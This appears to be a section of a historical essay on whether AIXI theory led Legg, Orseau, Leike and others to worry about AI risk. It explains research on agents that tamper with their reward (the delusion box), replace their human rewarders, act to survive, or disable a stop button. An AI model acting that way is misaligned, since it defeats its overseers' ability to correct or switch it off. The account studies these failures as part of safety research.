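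The reader also wrote to Carl Shulman, an associate of Yudkowsky's, who had claimed that Yudkowsky convinced "the AIXI originators" of a similar point. Shulman recalled overhearing part of a conversation between Yudkowsky and Jürgen Schmidhuber at a Singularity Summit some years earlier, in which Schmidhuber resisted at first and later agreed. Schmidhuber was a leading researcher at IDSIA, where Hutter continued to develop the theory after his first report, but Shulman had not witnessed Hutter himself agreeing.

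Yudkowsky told the reader to publish the denial. He said he had noticed that Hutter tended to unconvince himself of things and need convincing again. He added that people tend to believe they have always held their present opinions. He also admitted that he might have misremembered, and might even have planted a false memory in Shulman, though this last worry no longer applied once it was clear whom Shulman had overheard. His best evidence was a quite strong memory that Hutter had responded to the concern by inventing a variant of AIXI, which Yudkowsky called the Azathoth Equation, that discounts the future extremely steeply. Such an agent would stay in its box pressing its button as long as it did not expect anyone to disturb it within the next five seconds.

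The table above shows why a steep discount would help. If a reward loses half its value with every cycle of delay, all rewards after the fiftieth cycle together carry about one part in 10^15 of the total weight, so a seizure that takes 50 cycles to arrange is worth almost nothing to the agent. But the agent would be equally uninterested in any honest project that takes 50 cycles.

There is no recording, so the only evidence is two memories. If Yudkowsky remembered the equation correctly, Hutter took the problem seriously enough to propose a modification. But Hutter could have done that and still truthfully denied saying that AIXI would kill its users. He had already written in his book about agents threatening their teachers, so the two men probably disagreed less about whether there was a problem than about how sure anyone could be of the outcome.

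Neither Yudkowsky's account nor Hutter's fits the idea that studying the equation closely is enough to make someone worry. On Yudkowsky's account, Hutter knew the equation best and had worked with it for years, but he recognized the danger only when worried people talked to him. The mathematics then made the danger easier to see, but someone still had to point it out. On Hutter's account, he knew the equation, the argument and the people who were frightened by it, and after twelve years he still considered the question open. Yudkowsky's account leaves room for the theory to have made students worry if they also had a worried friend, as several of Hutter's later students did.

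### The delusion box

In 2011, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, made the informal argument formal. It started from AIXI and added a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The box runs a program that the agent writes, which can change any observation before the agent receives it. At the start, the box passes everything through unaltered. Ring worked at IDSIA and Orseau at AgroParisTech, a university in Paris, and neither was Hutter's student.

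An agent that maximises reward can program the box to show it the highest reward, 1, in every cycle. When would it do so? Let P be the probability, by the agent's own lights, that its environment contains such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P · 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, where the last term makes the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

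$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 50 per cent when honest earnings are 0, about 71 per cent when they are 0.6, as in the earlier example, and 91 per cent when they are 0.9. Only an agent that already receives the maximum never has a reason to switch.

Ring and Orseau then considered agents that do not maximise reward. A goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations indicate that it has reached the goal, and the amount halves with every step of delay. If reaching the real goal takes ten steps and the box can fake the sight of it in three, their formula implies that the agent will use the box once it puts the probability that a box exists above 1 in 128. An agent designed to predict its observations correctly will also use the box, to feed itself something monotonous. But an agent designed to gain knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing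 about the outside world from observations it has programmed for itself.

The result for the reward maximiser is almost a direct reply to Hutter's comparison with drugs. Ring and Orseau noted that the comparison is an obvious one, but that this agent, unlike a human addict, can still reason and receive information from the world. It replaces only the reward and still observes everything else.

The agent has good reason to keep watching, as the second half of the paper explains. There the environment stores the agent's program and can read and overwrite it. In a simplified case, the only thing that can happen to the agent is replacement by a simpleton agent whose box always shows 0. The original agent gets the full reward exactly when its program is intact, so a reward maximiser behaves like an agent whose sole purpose is to survive. The paper also considers the possibility that the goal-seeking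 agent first finds a safe place in which to enjoy its delusion, "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment".

That phrase is the closest the paper comes to describing harm to anyone. The problem it describes is that the agents fail to do what their designers wanted. Ring and Orseau offered most of their results as "statements" with "arguments", without claiming the rigour of theorems, and ended by recommending the knowledge-seeking agent as perhaps the best basis for AGI. If catastrophe had been their first fear, they would surely have asked what such an agent might do to people in order to learn from them. They seem to have arrived at the subject by relaxing the theory's unrealistic assumption that an agent stands outside its world, and finding that this caused problems. This paper and its companion on self-modification won them the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory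 Prize.

### Dewey and Hibbard

Daniel Dewey's paper at the same 2011 conference, "Learning What to Value", reverses the order, presenting the danger before AIXI. In the abstract, which Tyler (2011) reproduced in a discussion thread also titled *Learning What to Value*, Dewey begins with the "intelligence explosion" predicted by the statistician I. J. Good, in which machines repeatedly improve themselves. He says that the fate of human values will depend on whether such machines continue to act as intended, and only then turns to designs based on AIXI. The abstract doesn't show whether Dewey worried about AI before he studied AIXI, but he plainly wrote the paper because of the danger and used AIXI to analyse it.

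Dewey argued that AIXI-like agents will find and modify whatever part of the world generates their rewards. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) say that such an agent, if it depends on people for reward, will seek to replace them with a mechanism that delivers reward more reliably. Dewey's proposed remedy was the value learner, which considers many possible accounts of what is valuable and uses its experience as evidence about which is right, instead of maximising a reward signal. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the owner wants the garden watered and a 30 per cent chance that watering would do equal harm, it scores watering at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and doing nothing at 0. Holding down a button also scores 0, because it has no value under any of the accounts. The scheme depends on how well the designers specify what counts as evidence.

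Curt Welch, another participant in the thread, objected that this moves the problem without solving it. Any real machine needs hardware to calculate the value, that hardware is part of the world, and a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it can tamper with the calculator instead of the button. Tyler agreed that such designs were likely to go wrong unless their builders took special care, though he saw some difference between a goal wired into the agent and a goal it has to infer from a signal. Welch is right if the agent's goal is a high reading, but an agent that judges every plan by the values it has now will reject tampering, because it will see that a future with a broken calculator contains no watered garden. The mathematics of 2011 did not show whether anyone can build a learning machine that reliably judges plans this way.

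Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, began writing about superintelligent machines in 2001, in an article that used learning from reward as its framework. Yudkowsky later cited the article as an example of technical failure, asking whether a superintelligence trained to value smiling human faces might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that this scenario put drama before reason, because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a small drawing from a face. He added that learning from reward was simply a framework for separating an AI's motives from the means of achieving them, and he listed Legg and Hutter among the respected researchers who used it.

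The delusion box shows what is missing from that reply. A reward maximiser in the box can know that the signal is fake and that its designers wanted something else, and still choose the signal because that is what it maximises. Greater intelligence alone would not make it do what they wanted.

By 2012 Hibbard was publishing a remedy for this problem. It requires an agent with some prior knowledge of its environment, and it replaces the reward with a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, which the agent applies to its own model of the world. If the rule counts healthy people, the agent would gain nothing by taping a photograph of healthy people over its camera, because its model would contain the same number of people as before, plus a photograph. Hibbard took the idea from humans, most of whom avoid addictive drugs because they foresee that addiction would change their motives in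 ways they now think bad. Part of Hutter's comparison therefore still holds, but only for agents that score the world as they model it, which AIXI does not do.

The idea's obvious weakness is that it requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short defence of the idea, replies that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways first, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That is true, but it does not make an accurate model any easier to obtain. The remedy also doesn't specify what the agent should count, which was the problem the smiley faces illustrated.

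Hibbard was thinking about superintelligence a decade before he wrote about the delusion box, so universal AI did not introduce him to the subject, but it may well have changed his view of where the danger lay. In 2006 he defended reward as a neutral framework, but his 2012 solution required giving it up. Yudkowsky, who had argued with him at length, may also have contributed to this change. In a later paper, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard credited Hutter with having discussed agents that corrupt the source of their rewards, and listed MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, as one of his two affiliations.

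In their 2014 article, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Hibbard valued AIXI as the first model of general intelligence exact enough for people to prove things about whole classes of future machines before anyone could build them. They compared this with Butler Lampson's 1973 theoretical work on keeping programs from leaking information, which exposed a problem that computer security researchers then worked on. Their argument did not depend on AIXI being a promising way to build AGI, and they mentioned that some experts thought it was not. People who were already worried about AI therefore had a strong reason to learn this mathematics.

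### Laurent Orseau

Of these researchers, Orseau is the best candidate for someone whose concern about AI came from the theory. In 2010 he examined whether AIXI is as good as its definition suggests, in "Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors". He argued that such an agent can stop exploring for good once it judges an experiment too risky, and in 2011 he and Ring reused the technique for an agent whose only goal is survival. They then introduced the delusion box, and in 2012 they published two more papers, on agents whose computing takes place inside the world. One result from that year is that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, the simplest random agent can sometimes beat the most intelligent deterministic one. Each step in this theoretical programme dropped another convenient assumption of the original model, and the work led him towards problems that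 safety researchers also cared about.

Four years later, at DeepMind, he wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), on how to switch off a learning machine, with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied catastrophic risks. They imagined a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is more useful. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and carry it in. Suppose fetching earns a reward of 1 per trip, sorting earns 0.6, and it rains half the time. Interrupted trips earn nothing, so fetching averages 0.5 and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners never wanted that. If it could disable the stop button, it would get its average back up to 1, so the tampering argument applies to this button too.

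Orseau and Armstrong proposed having the robot learn as if it would not be interrupted again. They proved that Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of the best available action whatever the machine actually did, is already safely interruptible under suitable conditions. Sarsa, a related method, needs a small change because it learns from the actions actually taken. They also showed that an ideal, uncomputable agent like AIXI can be made safely interruptible, at least where the environment is computable and involves no chance.

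Orseau's publications come in the order that formation predicts, with theory first, then a flaw in the theory, then research meant to keep people in control of machines. But publication dates are better evidence of when he worked on a subject than of when he began to worry about it. He may have been uneasy about AI in 2010 and seen no way to write a theorem about it. Later sorting fits as well, because by 2016 he had an employer with an interest in safety and a co-author who had worked on AI risk for years. The theory had at least given him results that such people wanted. Everitt later worked on the same problem in Canberra. Legg, who wrote his thesis on AIXI when AI risk was still a mailing-list topic, was one of Orseau's employers by 2016.

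## Shane Legg from his doctorate to DeepMind, 2003 to 2014

None of Legg's known writings from before he began his doctorate in 2003 mention danger from AI. In 2011 he named it his top risk for the century. He spent more than half the years in between studying AIXI under Hutter. If the theory ever made a student worry, his writings from this period ought to show how.

### Measuring intelligence

Legg's best-known work with Hutter is a definition. AI researchers rarely explained what they meant by intelligence, and tests made for people were of little use for machines very unlike people. Legg collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

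$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, and μ (mu) is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more, as simple programs do in Solomonoff induction. The sum of the weighted rewards is the agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon).

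The measure favours breadth. A specialist program that earns the full reward of 1 in a single environment that takes 20 bits to describe, and nothing anywhere else, scores 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A mediocre all-rounder that earns 0.5 in a 3-bit environment and 0.5 in a 5-bit one scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.078, which is some 82,000 times as much. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises this same weighted sum, which makes the test somewhat circular. Like AIXI's optimality, the measure depends on the choice of computer U, because U fixes the program lengths.

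The formula matters for safety because it counts reward regardless of what the reward is for. If one environment rewards curing a disease and an equally complex one rewards spreading it, an agent gains the same score by mastering either. An agent can therefore be intelligent in this sense without being kind, though some people on the mailing lists had hoped that intelligence would bring kindness. But the formula is just as useful to someone who wants to build such a machine. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) suggested breeding intelligent programs by artificial evolution and using the measure to decide which ones survive.

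### Can anyone prove an AI friendly?

Legg's earliest dated writings on safety come from September 2006, three years into his doctorate. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) lists two posts from his blog, "Friendly AI is bunk" (9 September) and "Unprovability of friendly AI" (15 September). At the time, Yudkowsky wanted to design an AI whose friendliness towards people could be proved in advance and would last however much the AI changed itself.

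Legg was then proving theorems about what real programs, as opposed to ideal ones like AIXI, can predict. For any prediction program, one can build a sequence that it gets wrong at every step by making each term the opposite of what the program predicts. This sequence is hardly more complex than the program, because a few extra lines of code turn the program into one that generates the sequence. A program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a complexity of n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits itself, so no simple program can be a very powerful predictor.

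The next step uses an argument like Gödel's. Suppose a set of axioms could prove that a particular program predicts every sequence up to a complexity of a million bits. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found this one, and run the predictor named in it. The searching program needs only the axioms, some code and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. It would be a simple program that predicts as well as a complex one, which the previous result rules out. So beyond some level of complexity, powerful predictors exist, but nobody can prove that any particular program is one.

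This leads naturally to doubting that an AI can be proved friendly. Hibbard's *Open Source AI* summarises the debate on Legg's blog. Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that the AI's intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg, arguing that a machine must also carry out its intentions in the physical world.

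Legg's proof was flawed. The theorem about predictors also does not refute Yudkowsky, because it concerns proofs that a program is powerful. Someone might still prove that *if* a program is powerful, it is safe.

Legg probably took the style of his argument from universal AI, but other people reached the same conclusion without it. Goertzel and Pitt, who were building a quite different kind of AGI, thought it implausible that anyone could be certain how a far more intelligent being would behave. The posts also don't show whether Legg was worried in 2006. Someone who thinks friendliness can't be proved might conclude either that AGI is even more dangerous than Yudkowsky believed or that Yudkowsky was wasting his time.

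### The last chapter of the thesis

The University of Lugano accepted Legg's thesis in June 2008. Much of it came from joint papers with Hutter, but Legg said in the preface that the closing discussion was his own and had not appeared before. That discussion is the first long statement of his views on the dangers of AI.

Legg first argued that the human brain, if it is a machine, is surely not the most intelligent one physically possible. It weighs about 1.4 kg, runs on 25 watts and sends signals along its fibres at no more than 75 metres per second. The wires on a microchip carry signals about 4 million times as fast, and a computer can be larger than a brain. Legg then considered how somebody might build a more intelligent machine, by scaling down AIXI, simulating a brain or using artificial evolution. He claimed only that it was not obvious that all of these approaches would fail.

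Legg expected that once anyone demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a much larger machine would soon follow, and then the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described in 1965. He reasoned that people dominate the earth because of their intelligence, so machines that far surpassed them would be a source of enormous power, which could bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". Because societies have taken centuries to settle moral questions that now seem obvious, he thought even a small probability of such machines was reason enough to start work at once.

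Hardly any of this depends on AIXI. Good's argument was four decades old, and Legg cited Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for the computing power of the brain. A subscriber to SL4 would have recognised every step. The theory appears mainly as one possible route to AGI, and Legg's own theorems had made that route look harder.

The one exception comes near the end, where Legg quoted Lord Acton on absolute power and remarked that power amplifies intention. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power because, by definition, it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He and Hutter had turned this definition into a formula. It gives an exact meaning to the idea that intelligence is power, though many people had found the idea convincing without one.

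The omissions from Legg's chapter on the dangers of superintelligence are more telling. He drew heavily on Hutter's 2005 book, but the chapter mentions neither reward tampering nor the book's remark about agents that threaten their teachers. If the AIXI equation had frightened him, he would surely have included these dangers, the most frightening it presents.

Legg instead recommended AIXI to people who were already concerned. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI, and noted that it listed one of Hutter's papers among its core readings. Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the Institute, was examining whether AIXI theory could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines. Legg hoped that his gentle introduction to AIXI would draw more people into such research. If it did, the students who came after him would fit the selection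 explanation, in which people already worried about AI chose to study AIXI.

### The prize, the funding post and the Halloween talk

When he finished his doctorate, Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The money probably didn't prompt his thesis's praise for the Institute, because he wrote the praise before he had the prize, and the Swiss National Science Foundation had paid for the research. The foundation also gave him a postdoctoral grant.

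Legg continued to disagree with Yudkowsky. In autumn 2008, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay about his own past mistakes, he called it risky to try to solve friendliness before building an AGI. He thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He therefore expected a small group working on the harder problem to finish second, when its work would probably make no difference. Legg summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would probably kill everybody to one that almost certainly would. Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the outcome is good.

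Legg is clearly worried here, a few months after the thesis. His worry is about a race between research groups, and he did not derive it from the mathematics.

In August 2009 Legg proposed a way to organise AGI development. His impression of the Singularity Institute "from the outside" was that it trusted only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He compared this to betting on one horse, and a highly constrained one. He wanted a parent organisation that would back several promising AGI teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible. As the phrase "from the outside" shows, he evidently didn't think of himself as a member of the Institute, though he had taken its prize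 and praised it in his thesis.

Two months later, on 31 October, he gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, described the last of the talk's 43 slides. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations per second, researchers would have powerful algorithms explaining and replicating deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning), and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops, but there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

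These speeds connect the talk with the thesis, where Legg had estimated that the brain performs very roughly 10^16 operations per second and allowed that the true figure might be 100 times higher. Even then, a supercomputer performing 10^18 would be enough. AIXI appeared in the talk only as the cruder approximation that had learned to play Pac-Man and was now learning draughts, which Wood presented as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. The scenario was alarming because of how the timetable for AGI compared with the one for safety, and Legg could have made that comparison without knowing anything about universal AI.

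### The 2011 interview

In 2011, after co-founding DeepMind, Legg answered questions that a LessWrong contributor was e-mailing to AI researchers. Assuming no war or other disaster halted progress, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050.

The contributor then asked how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI". Legg said it depended on definitions. He thought people would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but extinction within a million years is very different from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. For the latter he wrote: "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that somebody had built the AI badly, so these figures aren't his overall odds of doom, though people often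 quote them that way. If there were an even chance of somebody building it badly, and well-built AI carried no such risk, the overall figure would be between 2.5 and 25 per cent. Legg considered prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He thought reducing the risk from AI required much more money, but that the larger obstacle was cultural, because few researchers took human-level AI within their lifetimes seriously. He also thought awareness of the risk was too low, but feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

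He was less sure than in 2008 about how fast an AI would improve itself. He now expected the people who understood a human-level system to scale it up first, with the machine improving itself only later. He thought this self-improvement might be very fast or might be impossible, because even theoretically optimal algorithms could gain less and less intelligence from more computing power. This argument about optimal algorithms is the clearest sign of his training in the interview, and it is a reason to worry less.

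The contributor also asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, much less on how a human-level AI would work. They could usefully study some theoretical questions, but he expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. His answer is surprising because he had spent five years on a highly abstract model of AGI and had published a measure of intelligence. One reader objected that people can study a range of possible designs and check that they are all safe before building any of them.

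In December 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his AGI forecast unchanged, with a mean of 2028, and he told TIME in 2023 that he still had not changed his mind. Studying AIXI seems to have had no effect on when he expected AGI.

### DeepMind

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis's. According to TIME, the company's mission was to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems, so the founders did not set it up as a safety organisation. Peter Thiel was an early investor. Legg had listed him in his thesis as a speaker at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference.

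DeepMind's concern with safety came mainly from Legg, its chief scientist, who led its technical work on AGI safety. In job interviews he often brought up how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how applicants reacted. Many found this "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of its deal to buy DeepMind in 2014.

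Like the plan of August 2009, DeepMind was a single project, but it departed from the plan by putting building AGI first, with safety research alongside that would become more important as the systems improved. Critics can point out that another strong competitor makes a race faster. Legg had already answered in 2008 that the first powerful AGI is the one that matters. That argument justifies founding a laboratory only if the laboratory is likely to be both early and more careful than its rivals.

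He has since become more hopeful. In 2023 he told TIME there was a 70 per cent chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended. He argued that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not taken this into account. By TIME's account, his preoccupation with AGI and its risks went back more than two decades, to before the doctorate, but the forecast is the only belief the profile dates to those years. He did not attribute the worry to AIXI in the profile, the thesis or the 2011 interview.

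### What the doctorate changed

Legg may well have become worried while he was a doctoral student, since the first clear evidence of his worry dates from 2008. But his case gives little support to the idea that universal AI caused it. His reasons were available on the mailing lists before he left for Switzerland, and he could have given them after a doctorate on neural networks. There is even less sign that the theory changed the focus of a worry he already had, because he wrote about races, sudden leaps in ability and concentrated power, and hardly at all about reward signals.

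The theory had more influence on which problems Legg thought were worth working on. He had proved how little anyone can prove about powerful programs, so he distrusted plans that began with a proof of safety and wanted to study working systems instead. Even this influence is uncertain, since Goertzel and Hibbard held similar views without the same training.

The best-supported effect of the doctorate is that it kept Legg in AGI research, as distinct from AI safety. After Webmind closed, Hutter offered him supervision, joint papers and a salaried post in a subject that, Legg wrote in his acknowledgements, many funding agencies would not support. Later sorting into safety jobs hardly applies to him, because no such jobs existed yet. He helped to create some, and by the time Jan Leike was looking for a doctoral subject, a student worried about AI could find both Legg's thesis and DeepMind.

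## Jan Leike's choice of AIXI for his doctorate, 2012 to 2017

Legg had hoped his introduction to AIXI would bring people concerned about safety to the theory. Leike recommended that introduction to readers of his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016). In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he dated his interest in AGI safety to around 2012, before his work on AIXI, when he was a master's student trying to decide what to do with his career.

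At the time, Leike worked on software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should. He worked on termination analysis, which means proving that a program eventually stops, and kept publishing on it with Matthias Heizmann of the University of Freiburg during his doctorate. Hutter's theory suited his background. Leike said AIXI excited him because it was a formal model of what AGI could look like, and one could prove things about it. He could have liked it for that reason without ever worrying about AI.

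### How much the account shows

Leike's account supports the view that worried students chose AIXI better than anything Legg said, since someone interested in AGI safety presumably thinks that AGI might be unsafe. But Leike did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was, or what he had been reading. He also did not mention danger when he explained why he chose AIXI. He said that nobody knew in 2012 which approach would lead to AGI, and that the purpose of his doctorate was to understand AGI from a high-level theoretical perspective.

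His earlier statements fill in only part of this. In March 2018 he described his career on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In the transcript, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he called his decision to start a doctorate in machine learning a very good one, but he didn't say when he had become interested in safety, and Wiblin didn't ask. In the abstract for *General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2015), a talk he gave in Cambridge in December 2015, he wrote that he would introduce AIXI, "point out some of its problems" and discuss solutions. The problems he named were how an agent should explore and when it counts as optimal. He didn't mention catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about what he believed, because he was speaking to engineers.

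Leike's thesis, dated November 2016, is the earliest known document in which he expresses worry about AI. He wrote in its conclusion that if machines surpassed human intelligence, it would be the biggest event in human history. He said that people might then have as little influence over large-scale events as chimpanzees have today, and that nobody knew how to align such machines with human values, even in theory. He thought the machines might be centuries or only a few years away, and wrote that "we are currently completely unprepared for the consequences".

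Leike credited the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge with recognising the danger first, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom with making it widely known. Much of what he cited dates from his doctorate, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Elon Musk's $10 million gift for safety research in 2015. The conclusion therefore can't show what he believed in 2012.

In the conclusion of his thesis, Leike argued that if AI threatens human existence, people need a formal theory of it to find technical ways of reducing the danger. He also argued that the theory should assume as little as possible, since nobody knows how such an AI will work. A student who believed this in 2012 would have had an excellent reason to choose AIXI. But people also use a thesis's conclusion to justify the years they spent on it, so Leike may have worked out the reason afterwards. In 2019 he again said that he had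 wanted to do something general because he didn't know what AGI would look like. His consistency makes it more likely that he remembered correctly why he chose theory, but it doesn't show when he began to worry about AI.

The acknowledgements suggest that his interest in safety grew in Canberra. Leike thanked four friends, among them his fellow student Daniel Filan, for encouraging him to read "more" of LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex, which implies that he had already read some. He also thanked MIRI for enabling him to run MIRIx workshops, local meetings for research on its problems. He was spending time on safety before DeepMind hired him, which counts against the idea that a job drew him to it. But friends who read LessWrong could have influenced him just as much if his thesis had been about something else.

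### The dogmatic prior

Most of Leike's doctoral work concerned what AIXI can and cannot do. ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan* lists ten papers on universal AI from 2014 to 2017, and none of their titles mentions safety. In 2015 he and Hutter published "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality", which undermined Hutter's own claim that AIXI was the best possible agent.

The difficulty is choosing the computer U, which determines the programs' lengths and therefore their weights. A poor choice does little harm to Solomonoff's predictor, because new data keep contradicting the wrong programs. If the choice makes the correct program five bits longer, the upper limit on the predictor's total squared shortfall rises by only about 1.7.

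An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Suppose that it is sitting still and earning an average reward of 0.1 per cycle, although it could earn 0.9 by getting up. Imagine a computer U on which the shortest programs describe a world where sitting still works as usual but any other action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. If the programs without hell are five bits longer, they have 1/32 of the weight of those with it, so the agent puts the probability of a world without hell at 1 in 33. The most it can expect from getting up is then

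$$\tfrac{1}{33}\cdot 1+\tfrac{32}{33}\cdot 0\approx 0.03$$

This is less than 0.1, so the agent stays where it is. Each further cycle of sitting still fits both kinds of program equally well, so the odds never change and the agent never finds out that it was wrong. Leike called such a set of starting weights a dogmatic prior. A suitable choice of U can lock AIXI into any behaviour that a program can describe, as long as that behaviour earns some reward.

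The same trick affects Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, so Leike called the measure entirely subjective. AIXI is also optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but he showed that this is true of every agent. If two agents act differently, some computable environment rewards the first one's choice and punishes the other's.

The result makes reward tampering less certain. An AIXI that expected hell for touching the reward button would leave it alone, so whether AIXI seizes the button depends partly on U. This fits Hutter's remark that such questions are open. But choosing U to keep an agent honest isn't a practical way to make it safe, because somebody would have to write a program that describes honest work in every situation, and anyone who could do that would have little need for AIXI.

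### Thompson sampling

In 2016 Leike, Hutter, Tor Lattimore and Laurent Orseau, a co-inventor of the delusion box, showed that a different agent avoids the trap. It uses Thompson sampling, an old method for deciding when to experiment. The agent draws one possible environment at random according to the current weights, instead of averaging over all of them. It acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then updates the weights and draws again.

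In the example, each draw has a 1 in 33 chance of producing a world without hell. When that happens, the agent gets up, finds that nothing terrible follows, and discards the programs that predicted hell. It has a 99 per cent chance of getting up within 150 draws. Leike and his co-authors proved that in any computable environment, the expected gap in performance between this agent and the best possible one shrinks to zero over time, a property called asymptotic optimality. Orseau had already shown that AIXI lacks this property.

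The guarantee has a serious gap for safety because it compares the agent with the best that anyone could do *from the agent's present position*. A robot that has driven off a cliff can earn nothing, but neither could the best possible agent in its place, so the wrecked robot counts as optimal. If an environment contains an inescapable trap, a Thompson sampler will eventually enter it while exploring. Leike also considered regret, which counts all the reward an agent has lost since the beginning. He proved that the average regret per step shrinks to zero in environments that let an agent recover from its mistakes, given mild conditions on how it discounts the future. He noted in the introduction to his thesis that the real world is full of irrecoverable mistakes, and that the learning programs of the time could learn about bad situations only by getting into them.

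### Agents that predict each other

Leike's most direct contact with safety researchers during his doctorate was a 2016 paper, written with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, on how agents like AIXI can learn to predict each other. AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute, and no program can compute AIXI. It therefore gives zero weight to any environment containing a second AIXI, and no evidence can raise a weight of zero. To learn to predict each other, agents must start by giving each other's actual behaviour some weight, which game theorists call a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large set of behaviours that also contains the best responses of agents who reason about that whole set.

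The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. A program can ask whether some program's chance of printing 1 is above a given number. The oracle must answer correctly unless the chance equals that number, in which case it may answer at random. Without this exception, a program could create a contradiction by asking whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then doing the opposite of what the answer implies. A consistent "yes" or "no" would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed. Agents with access to such an oracle can include one another among the possibilities they consider.

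Leike illustrated the result with matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match and the second if they differ. Suppose the first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always showing heads, while the second could do better by switching to tails. With dogmatic priors, both may carry on like this forever because each expects any change to lead to hell. Two Thompson samplers instead end up showing heads and tails about equally often, so neither can gain much by changing its play.

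This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that AIXI cannot recognise itself in an opponent. However, Leike pointed out that his agents might still never cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because constant defection by both players is also stable. A researcher didn't have to be worried about AI to work on the problem either. Game theorists had studied it since at least 1993, and Hutter had listed it as an open question in 2009.

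None of these theorems shows how to make an agent do what people intend. Unlike Legg, Leike discussed reward tampering in his thesis, but only briefly in the introduction, as one of four ways in which game-playing programs fell short of general AI. He wrote that these programs were not yet intelligent enough to tamper with their rewards, but that the problem would grow as they improved. He defended his theoretical work by comparing it with Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on how a computer could play chess in principle. That paper's central idea, searching through possible moves and replies, later helped Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

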